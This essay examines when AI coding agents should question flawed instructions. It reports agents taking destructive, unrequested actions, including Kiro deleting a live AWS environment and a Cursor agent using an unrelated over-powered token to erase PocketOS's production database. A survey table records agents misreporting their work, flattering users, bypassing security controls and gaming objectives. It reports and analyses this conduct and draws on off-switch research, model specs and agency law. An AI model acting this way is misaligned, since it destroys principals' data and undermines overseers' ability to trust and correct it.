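In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, the newspaper's sources said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

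Amazon blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon added that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. It then required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

Amazon's account explains how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. If the agent's role was broader than the task required, a narrower one would have blocked the deletion, so by the correction test at least part of the fault lies in the agent's authority. The newspaper's account is compatible with Amazon's but concerns the agent's judgement, since a more cautious agent with the same role might have repaired the environment instead of deleting it.

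Whether the agent overstepped depends on what the engineers asked it to do, which neither account includes. Deleting the environment would have gone far beyond a request to fix a small fault, but it would have been within the scope of a request for a clean rebuild.

Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that does not mean one would have. The Decoder finds the new safeguards hard to reconcile with simple user error. That inference is also weak, because a second reviewer is a sensible precaution against mistakes by either engineers or agents.

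A later incident at Amazon is closer to a case of flawed instructions. In March 2026, after several outages on its retail website, Amazon said that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The same tool would presumably have given better advice if someone had updated the wiki. Because a person carried out the advice, the case shows how an AI system can pass on an old error, but not how an agent acts on one.

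### PocketOS and the over-powered token

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, is the founder's account of the incident. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

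To do so, it searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers had no record of bookings for people arriving to collect cars. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), Railway recovered the data two days later.

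The token was too powerful. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms that the token carried the widest access the company offers. Railway had narrower tokens but had not made it obvious which one to choose. Crane claims that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but none limited to a single operation such as changing domains. A narrower token might still not have saved the database if the domains and the data belonged to the same project.

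A token actually limited to domain changes would have prevented the loss, so the case passes the correction test. But the agent was also at fault. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it used a credential meant for another job.

Crane presents the agent's "confession" as proof that it knowingly broke its rules. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. Git is software that tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a cloud volume. A competent reader would still have understood the rule's purpose, and the agent also broke an instruction never to guess.

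The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. When someone asks a language model to explain an earlier action, it produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the action. The rules the agent quotes are better evidence because anyone with access to the project can check them.

### Cases from autumn 2026

None of the more recent incidents has a public account as detailed as Grigorev's. In November, the law professor William Baude lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber some pages, a request that contained no error. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

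TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a developer's complaint from September that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The evidence is a Reddit post that no longer exists. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent to modify only a test copy. The copy contained a directory junction (a Windows link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one) that led to the real files. If this is right, the developer gave a sensible instruction but wrongly assumed that the test copy was separate from the original. Removing the link beforehand, or having the agent check for links before deleting, would have saved the files.

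In October, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season of television weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The agent may have had more access than its task required, but nobody can judge this without knowing the task.

### What users complain about

The largest collection of user reports comes from Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They gathered 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities, some focused on coding and others on AI agents more broadly. They drafted a list of failure categories from 120 posts, used a language model to look for missing ones, and settled on 23. The model then searched the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, about 2.7% of all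 posts. On a test sample, its labels were usually right, but it missed about a third of the failures that human coders had identified.

| Group | Share of failures | Categories within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), wasting resources (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected procedure (11.5%), making an unsuitable plan (1.8%), failing to adapt to changes (0.5%) |
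| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its actions (10.3%), its environment (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Doing unrequested work (7.5%), taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%), bypassing a security control (1.3%), asking needlessly (1.2%), leaving its assigned role (0.8%), delegating too much to other agents (0.6%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%), deferring to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flattery (1.3%), overrating its own work (0.5%) |
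| Exposing information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | A single category, close to specification gaming |

The study cannot show how many of these failures began with a flawed instruction from the user. Mittal and colleagues told the model that the subject of a failure "is always the agent, not the user", and that it should prefer "no failure" when it was unclear whether the agent was to blame, so a post from the manager who had used the wrong activity field would probably not have counted. The closest category, deferring to the user against the evidence, accounts for 90 failures. It covers agents that accept a user's wrong belief or suggestion, but not cases in which the agent had no evidence that the user was wrong.

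The researchers also asked 73 experienced users how they would respond to particular failures. Those who had experienced the failure in question most often proposed changing the instructions as a long-term remedy, which made up 36% of the remedies they proposed. This figure doesn't measure how many failures came from bad instructions, because people often add a warning after an agent ignores a clear request.

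### Why these reports give no rates

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by Cyera, which sells AI security products, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Calculating how often agents cause damage also requires the total number of tasks they carried out. The rate would be about one in a thousand if those cases came from 200,000 tasks, and about one in a million if they came from 200 million.

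The relative frequencies are unreliable too. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 participants written examples of the failures, and 14 to 17 people judged each category. Of the 17 who judged deference to a mistaken user, 15 had experienced it, more than for almost any other failure. Yet it made up only 1.4% of the failures on Reddit. Across all 23 categories, the share of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with the share of participants who had experienced them (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement).

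People complain about what they notice, so incident reports probably understate how often flawed instructions cause harm, though nobody knows by how much. A deleted database is obvious as soon as someone opens the website, which helps explain why deletions dominate the well-known incidents. The wrongly closed customer accounts would look like finished work, and the company might never connect a later fall in sales with the agent. Participants in Mittal and colleagues' study also expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice.

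Successful warnings are rarely reported. If Grigorev had taken the agent's advice and kept the two websites separate, he would have had no disaster to write about. A collection of accidents includes only the warnings that people ignored, so we can't tell from it whether agents have talked thousands of owners out of similar decisions or very few.

### Who assigns the blame

Who gets blamed usually depends on who is telling the story. Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault and, in his title, that he dropped the database. Nolan's headline attributed the database's destruction to an AI agent. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blamed Cursor and Railway, and attributed his own company's storage of the token to Railway's poor warnings. Abdelwahab accepted that Railway's product had faults but emphasised that the agent had acted on its own interpretation. Amazon, which sells Kiro, had an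 obvious interest in blaming the permissions.

Companies can also change their explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document about the retail outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion might have corrected a mistake or protected the company's reputation. Amazon publicly called the cause of the outage involving the outdated wiki "unrelated to AI". An engineer could have been misled by reading the wiki directly, but if companies describe such cases this way, records of AI incidents will leave out cases where an AI system passed on somebody else's error.

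Public databases can introduce errors. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes" and attributes the outage to a malfunction of the agent. But the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had allowed the agent to make changes, and Amazon said the engineer's role had overly broad permissions. A researcher who relied on the entry would record that the agent exceeded its authority, although the problem may have been that it was given too much authority.

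Sometimes an agent is blamed for damage it had no part in. In March 2026, a user who had accused Claude Code of destroying his work posted an update, reproduced in a Hacker News thread, saying that the cause was a program he had written himself and left running. Its settings pointed to his working folder, so it kept resetting the folder to match the online copy and erased every change he had not yet saved to the project's history.

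## When should an agent question an instruction instead of carrying it out?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have asked first, at the cost of a short delay. But questions take up people's time, and an agent that queried every instruction would save its principal very little work. The simplest rule is to ask when:

chance that the instruction is flawed × loss that asking would avert > cost of asking

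In the account-closing example, suppose each wrongly closed account costs the company $50 in staff time and lost business, or $80,000 for all 1,600. Asking the manager a question costs $20, including her time and the delay. If her answer would prevent the whole loss, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 4,000 (20 ÷ 80,000). If she has forgotten about the phone line and the question has only a one in ten chance of reminding her, asking about a flawed instruction saves $8,000 on average, and the threshold rises to 1 in 400.

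An agent should question a large job at a lower level of doubt than a small one, because a mistake could cause a larger loss. If it is told to close a single account, asking first could prevent a loss of at most $50, so it should ask only if it thinks the chance of an error is above 40%. A lower chance of error can justify a question when the instruction covers 8,000 accounts.

### When nobody knows the chance

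An agent that sees only log-in data can't estimate the chance that the activity field is wrong. By this rule, it should ask if it guesses that chance is 1 in 100 and go ahead if it guesses 1 in 10,000. Incident reports give no rates that would help it choose. It doesn't know the loss either, because it can't count the customers at risk without the phone records.

Guessing high to be safe can also produce more questions than a manager can read. Suppose an instruction rests on 40 assumptions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and causing an $80,000 loss. Each question is then worth $80 and costs $20, so the agent should ask all 40. If the company gives it 100 such jobs a week, the manager will receive 4,000 questions. At five minutes each, they would take her 333 hours. She would soon start approving things without reading them, and the questions she didn't read would prevent no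 losses.

The agent can avoid part of the difficulty by working out how likely an error would have to be for asking to be worthwhile. Few people would claim that a database field they had never checked had less than a 1 in 4,000 chance of being wrong for a new purpose. This reasoning favours asking before large or irreversible actions, but it doesn't help the agent decide which of the 40 questions to ask. For that, the agent needs some idea of how a person's instructions relate to what she wants. Three papers from a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, model this relationship mathematically.

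### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is unsure how much its plan is worth to the human it serves. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's only goal is to benefit the human, who knows what the plan is worth to her.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of gaining the human $10,000 and a 10% chance of costing her $50,000.

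| Choice | Average value if the human always judges correctly |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $50,000 = $4,000 |
| Switch itself off | $0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000 |

Waiting is worth $5,000 more than acting, because acting carries a 10% chance of a $50,000 loss. This is the simple rule applied when asking is free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it gains whenever it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

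The result depends on the human's judgement. If she judges correctly with probability *r*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 9,000*r* − 5,000(1 − *r*) dollars. For waiting to be better than acting, *r* must be above about 64%. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

For a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a general formula:

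incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to approve a plan as its value to her rises. A manager who approves everything has a responsiveness of zero, so asking her achieves nothing.

When applied to fallible humans, the formula assumes that they make mistakes mostly when the choice hardly matters, but the manager who forgot the phone line is wrong about something that matters a lot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic, and extends the model to any pattern of human error.

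A robot with a wrong model of the human can become hard to correct. If it puts the chance of harm at 0.1% instead of 10%, acting at once appears to be worth $9,940, compared with about $9,890 for waiting for a human who judges correctly 99% of the time. The robot therefore acts without her. An underconfident robot defers to her too often and is not much use.

The human may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each sees only part of the situation, the robot sometimes does best by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational human.

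### Learning from a history of orders

The off-switch game covers a single decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that receives a series of orders and can obey each one or do something else. At first it doesn't know its owner's preferences, and it infers them from her orders. She knows her preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them.

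If a robot's model of its owner is right, the best robot that infers what she wants from her orders produces more value on average than one that always obeys. Her mistakes are random, so they tend to cancel out over many orders. The robot eventually learns what she wants and follows an order only when it is the best choice for her.

A robot's advantage over simple obedience can disappear when its model of the owner's preferences is wrong. In simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, and the owner's preferences depended on ten features of the outcome. Robots that were unaware of some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had simply obeyed. Robots that considered all ten features plus some irrelevant ones obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage.

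An agent can do serious harm when its model of what people want leaves out something they care about. In a hypothetical case, an agent believes that a company cares only about storage costs. The company tells it to keep seven years of old invoices, for tax reasons that the agent has never considered. The order looks like an obvious mistake to the agent, so it deletes the invoices.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for this problem. The robot obeys its first few orders and works out what it would have done each time if it had inferred its owner's preferences from that order alone. Its choice should nearly always match the order, because some set of preferences usually makes an order sensible. If the two often differ, the robot is probably missing something the owner cares about and should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the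 others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now.

The model fits a flawed policy poorly, because a manager who relies on the wrong activity field makes the same mistake in every order. An agent learning from those orders would conclude that she wants to close phone customers' accounts. The robot in the model also cannot ask questions, which makes the choice between obedience and good results starker than it needs to be.

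### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the goal a designer writes down as evidence about the goal she has in mind. In the paper's example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her stated goal ignores it. On a map without lava, a goal that penalised lava would produce the same behaviour. The robot should therefore consider both goals equally likely, even though Alice wrote only one of them.

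The method assumes that designers tend to choose goals that work well in the setting they expect:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in the expected setting)

Here β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing goals. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal. The robot samples likely goals and chooses a route that does well even under whichever one it scores lowest on, which keeps it away from lava.

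The researchers tested this on small grid maps. The designer expected 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took the goal literally, even without a lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

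The activity field is a similar case. The company defined it for sending reminder emails, where it hardly mattered whether phone calls counted as activity. The definition is therefore very weak evidence about whether calls should count when the agent closes accounts. An agent that knew the field's history would have a specific reason to ask about this assumption before the other 39.

But the method can fail if the true goal is not among those the robot considers. An agent that never thinks of phone contact has no alternative to its own definition of activity. Lava looked different from familiar terrain in the raw data, but a phone customer's log-in record looks exactly like that of someone who has left. The method also makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold.

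Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a robot will make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having designers compare possible goals. It assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true goal, even if she wrote down the wrong one.

The forgetful manager arguably meets that assumption, since she wants to keep active customers and is wrong only about how to identify them. If the agent asks her whether "activity" means log-ins, she will repeat her mistake. If it asks whether she would close the account of someone who phones every month, she will probably say no and remember the phone line. An agent that hasn't thought of phone calls could still ask how customers deal with the company.

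### The case for deference

An agent that overrides instructions it believes are wrong is dangerous when it is mistaken. Suppose that 1 in 100 instructions is flawed, and that the agent suspects 90% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 instructions, it will suspect 90 flawed ones and 495 sound ones, so most of its suspicions will be wrong. For most to be right, it would have to suspect fewer than about 1 in 110 sound instructions.

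Overriding all 585 instructions could still do less harm than obeying them all if obeying a flawed instruction did more than 5.5 times as much harm as overriding a sound one. But the principal might not discover the overrides, and then she couldn't correct them. Copies of the agent would also tend to share its mistaken beliefs, so its bad judgement can spread as widely as a bad definition.

OpenAI also favors deference because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It describes benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

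### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs learn to refuse a command to go forward when a car is coming or there is a drop ahead. Trainers call this "intelligent disobedience". A dog that always obeyed would be dangerous to a handler who can't see the traffic.

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) argues that a care home robot should disobey requests with undesirable consequences and suggest another solution where possible. In one example, a resident with a mental condition asks for a knife in the dining room. The robot must consider the danger to everyone present, but it must also respect residents' autonomy, and the resident may only want to cut up a meal.

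The guide dog is a good model when the agent knows something the principal doesn't and can stop safely. The account-closing agent meets both conditions if it finds notes of recent phone calls, because closing the accounts can wait a day. An agent that controls a water company's chemical dosing doesn't meet the second condition, because stopping the treatment could also make people ill.

The comparison has other limits. Dogs learn to recognise a small set of physical dangers, so they probably raise far fewer false alarms than an agent judging company policies would. A handler also notices immediately when the dog stops, while a manager may not notice that an agent has left some accounts open. And the dog only refuses to move, without deciding that the handler should go somewhere else.

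### Asking, declining and substituting

Arguments about obedience often treat three different responses as one. They have very different consequences when the agent's doubt turns out to be wrong.

| Response | In the account-closing example | If the agent's doubt is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The agent reports the phone notes and waits for an answer. | The manager loses a few minutes. |
| Declining | The agent says that it will not close the accounts and explains why. | The manager has to find another way to do the job. |
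| Substituting its own plan | The agent keeps the phone customers' accounts open without permission. | The company doesn't get what it asked for and may not know. |

At $20 each, asking about all 585 suspicions would cost $11,700, including $9,900 for sound instructions. That is expensive, but the manager could still have every sound instruction carried out. An agent can therefore reasonably ask on much weaker evidence than it would need to decline, and decline on weaker evidence than it would need to act on its own plan.

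When an agent substitutes its own judgement for an instruction, the substitution can be hard to recognise if it looks helpful. For example, an agent that quietly skips the phone customers hides the faulty definition from the manager. If the agent leaves those accounts until last and reports why, the manager can still decide what to do with them.

An agent has not really questioned an instruction if it raises a concern but carries on without waiting for a reply, as o4-mini did with the insecure file permission. Evidence that stopping to ask helps is still limited, since AuthorizationBench did not show that consulting the principal prevented overstepping.

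### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgement in situations that specific instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

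*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a revised Spec under which the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If the model expects that the person might not endorse the request on reflection, it should check, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. But the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out overlooked consequences, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI, including those in the Spec.

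Under these rules, the account-closing agent would mention the phone notes and then accept the manager's answer. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as letting people make their own mistakes after a warning. The new version also makes controlling side effects a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. A careless user could therefore remove one of the protections against careless instructions.

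*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's model, Claude, to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to ask when something is ambiguous. Claude should point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the principal's decision. If it disagrees, it can raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, but it must not deceive or sabotage its principals. Waiting for an answer can take a lot of time during long tasks, so the constitution suggests that Claude make its choices clear and reversible so that it can keep working. It advises particular caution just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

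Both documents therefore allow asking and declining, and discourage models from substituting their own plans. Under the constitution, Claude should also follow an operator's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, but give less benefit of the doubt to more harmful instructions. This is sensible, because companies can't explain every policy to an agent. But an agent with no other information would probably carry out an instruction to close accounts after 12 months without a log-in, because that is a plausible business policy.

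Both documents state what the developers want, and agents don't always behave that way, as their failures to ask in HiL-Bench showed.

### The law of agency

Courts have long dealt with human agents whose instructions were incomplete. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agent's actual authority includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. If a principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier, the agent may choose one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

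Implied authority is harder to judge when circumstances change. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees. A request to buy groceries might imply finding the best price, but during a bird flu outbreak an agent would have to choose between paying far more than usual and leaving out a staple food.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, bases an agent's authority on the agent's reasonable understanding of the principal's instructions and objectives, so a literal reading of the instructions is not always enough. A human clerk who read the notes of recent phone calls and closed the accounts anyway might have exceeded his authority, even though the written instruction covered those accounts.

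The *Restatement* also requires agents to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that they know, or should know, she would want or that matter to their duties, unless telling her would breach a superior duty to someone else. The clerk who found the notes would normally have to tell the manager about them. A clerk with only the log-in data would have nothing to report unless he should have known about the phone line. Agents must also obey lawful instructions, so if the manager heard about the calls and still wanted the accounts closed, the clerk could close them or resign, but he couldn't secretly keep them open.

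These duties match the case for asking, but the law enforces them by making human agents liable. Riedl and Desai point out that software agents don't face financial or criminal penalties. An AI agent will therefore tell its principal about the phone notes only if its training or instructions lead it to.

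## Are such accidents inevitable, or can organisations prevent them?

When neither an agent nor its manager notices that an instruction is wrong, only the rest of the organisation can catch the mistake. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about how well organisations do this in hazardous work. Normal accident theory holds that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. High reliability theory holds that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents because of how they work. Several of the best-known cases in this debate involve a wrong instruction, though neither theory was developed to explain such instructions.

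### Three Mile Island

Normal accident theory grew out of the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

1. The pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor began to overheat. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left the valves in their pipes closed.
2. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as intended. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped.
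3. An indicator light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. It showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
4. A gauge showed plenty of water. The operators had learned in training not to overfill the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. In fact, steam in the reactor was pushing up the level at the gauge while the core ran dry.
5. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was happening. By the end, more than half of the core had melted.

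The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Investigators blamed them for cutting back the water, but the operators were following their training. The people who wrote that training had not considered that a reactor could lose water while the gauge rose.

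Perrow blames the accident on two properties of the plant. The plant was interactively complex, meaning its parts could affect one another in ways its operators did not expect. It was also tightly coupled, meaning one step followed another with little time or slack to intervene. His examples show that either property can occur without the other.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
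| **Simple interactions** | Assembly line: a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. | Dam: people understand a breach at once but may be unable to stop it. |
| **Complex interactions** | University: surprises are common, but there is time to find another teacher or reverse a decision. | Nuclear plant: people may not understand a problem before it spreads. |

Designers cannot test every combination of failures. A system with only 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failed parts and more than 3.9 million possible groups of four. When an unforeseen combination defeats the safeguards, the result is what Perrow calls a system accident. He calls it "normal", meaning that it follows from the nature of the system, even if it is very rare.

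He therefore considers few accidents inevitable. He regards Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable results of large mistakes by designers, managers and workers.

Even Three Mile Island may not have been inevitable. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the whole combination of failures, but an engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had already identified the flawed instruction. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the engineer had urged the company to send operators clearer instructions 13 months before the accident, but the company sent none.

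### Safeguards that add danger

Perrow argues that adding backups and alarms, the obvious response to unexpected failures, also makes a system more complex and so creates new ways for it to fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

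Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Challenger's booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first, which helped persuade managers that a cold-weather launch would be safe. Leveson and colleagues note that the first seal's failure led to the second's.

How much a backup helps depends on whether failures are independent. If a pump and its backup each fail independently on 1 in 100 occasions, both will fail on 1 in 10,000. But if a shared cause, such as a power cut, also disables both on 1 in 1,000 occasions, it causes most of the double failures, and a third pump on the same power supply would hardly help. A wrong instruction is also a shared cause of failure, because it misleads everyone who follows it.

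### Central control or local judgement?

Perrow argues that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need conflicting kinds of management. They need central control because tight coupling makes events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, but they also need local discretion because, in a complex system, only the operators nearest to an unexpected event can work out what is going on. He thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to provide both. He proposes making dangerous systems simpler and slower, moving or shrinking them, and shutting some down.

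A group at the University of California, Berkeley, thought some organisations had already escaped the dilemma. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes life aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. The group was also studying air traffic control and a Californian power grid.

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flights immediately if he sees a danger, without asking a superior. Nobody punishes him if he is wrong, and officers often praise him publicly if he is right. Officers from different units plan the next day's flights by arguing and negotiating, and rarely need a higher authority to break a deadlock. Rochlin and colleagues think formal rank helps this work, because relative positions are largely settled and people have less reason to compete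 over them.

Karl Weick, another high reliability theorist, proposed a more general answer to the dilemma. An organisation first trains everyone in the same assumptions and then lets them decide for themselves, so that their decisions fit together without orders from above. But if a shared assumption is wrong, people will make the same mistake independently.

Leveson and colleagues add that the sailor only has authority to stop a landing, which is almost always safe at sea because there is little other traffic. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may come dangerously close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local judgement works best when people have a safe way to stop, and otherwise they need to know what is happening elsewhere in the system.

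### What carrier crews catch

When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a wire that stops it. Crews have to set the machinery behind the wires for each aircraft's weight. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship listen as others call out and repeat the settings, and anyone who hears something unexpected can speak up. By April 1987, aircraft had landed this way on USS Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, and there was no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years.

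The listeners are checking for departures from the routine, so they would be less likely to notice a mistake in the routine itself. If the table of settings gave a wrong figure for a new aircraft, a dozen people might hear it and agree that it was correct.

Crew turnover on carriers is more likely to expose bad rules. Almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months, and newcomers bring new ideas while long-serving petty officers defend the old ways. Rochlin and colleagues found that the resulting arguments led crews to scrutinise every detail repeatedly, including standard procedures. They call the Navy's manuals a "book of historical errors" because the manuals prohibit actions known to have ended badly. Rules written this way cannot cover mistakes that nobody has made yet.

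Weick and his colleagues later listed five habits of highly reliable organisations. The last column of the table applies them to the company that closed its phone customers' accounts.

| Habit | What people do | In the account-closing company |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small errors as signs of a larger problem | Someone asks why a regular phone customer received a reminder for inactive customers. |
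| Reluctance to simplify | Question convenient categories | Someone doubts that "no log-in" means "inactive". |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of the work as it happens | The manager regularly hears from the staff who answer the phones. |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to recover from errors they did not foresee | Staff have practised restoring closed accounts. |
| Deference to expertise | Let the people who know most decide, whatever their rank | A phone operator can halt the closures. |

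Four of these habits could reveal the bad definition before the company closed all the accounts, and resilience would limit the damage. But they all depend on somebody coming across a phone customer and having time to speak up.

People can also abandon such habits quickly. In 2001, the American submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), a newsletter about safety in anaesthesia, reports that the sonar operator and a technician did not question their commander's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. It describes the crew as going from high to low reliability within hours.

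### Sagan's nuclear near misses

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, using declassified records. The armed forces seemed likely to fit high reliability theory because they had strict discipline, many backups and strong reasons to avoid an accident.

One near miss happened on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Around midnight, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised the alarm, which put other bases on alert for saboteurs. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm system wrongly, so the signal for a Soviet attack sounded instead. Sagan told Racket, a Minnesota news site, that the pilots, whose planes carried nuclear weapons, fully believed an attack had begun and started their engines.

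The intruder at Duluth was a bear. A commander at Volk Field phoned Duluth to check. According to Mental Floss, the planes were about to take off when a car raced down the tarmac and signalled them to stop.

The pilots were faithfully obeying a wrong signal. The wiring mistake had done no harm until somebody raised a sabotage alarm, so it resembled a latent specification error, although it was presumably made in the installation rather than the plans.

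Each theory can explain the night. As Perrow would expect, a bear in one state and a wiring mistake in another combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and the crisis left only minutes to sort it out. But a commander doubted the signal, checked it with a source outside his base and stopped the planes. Sagan gives more credit to individual common sense than to the system. High reliability theorists could reply that a good organisation deliberately leaves room for such judgement.

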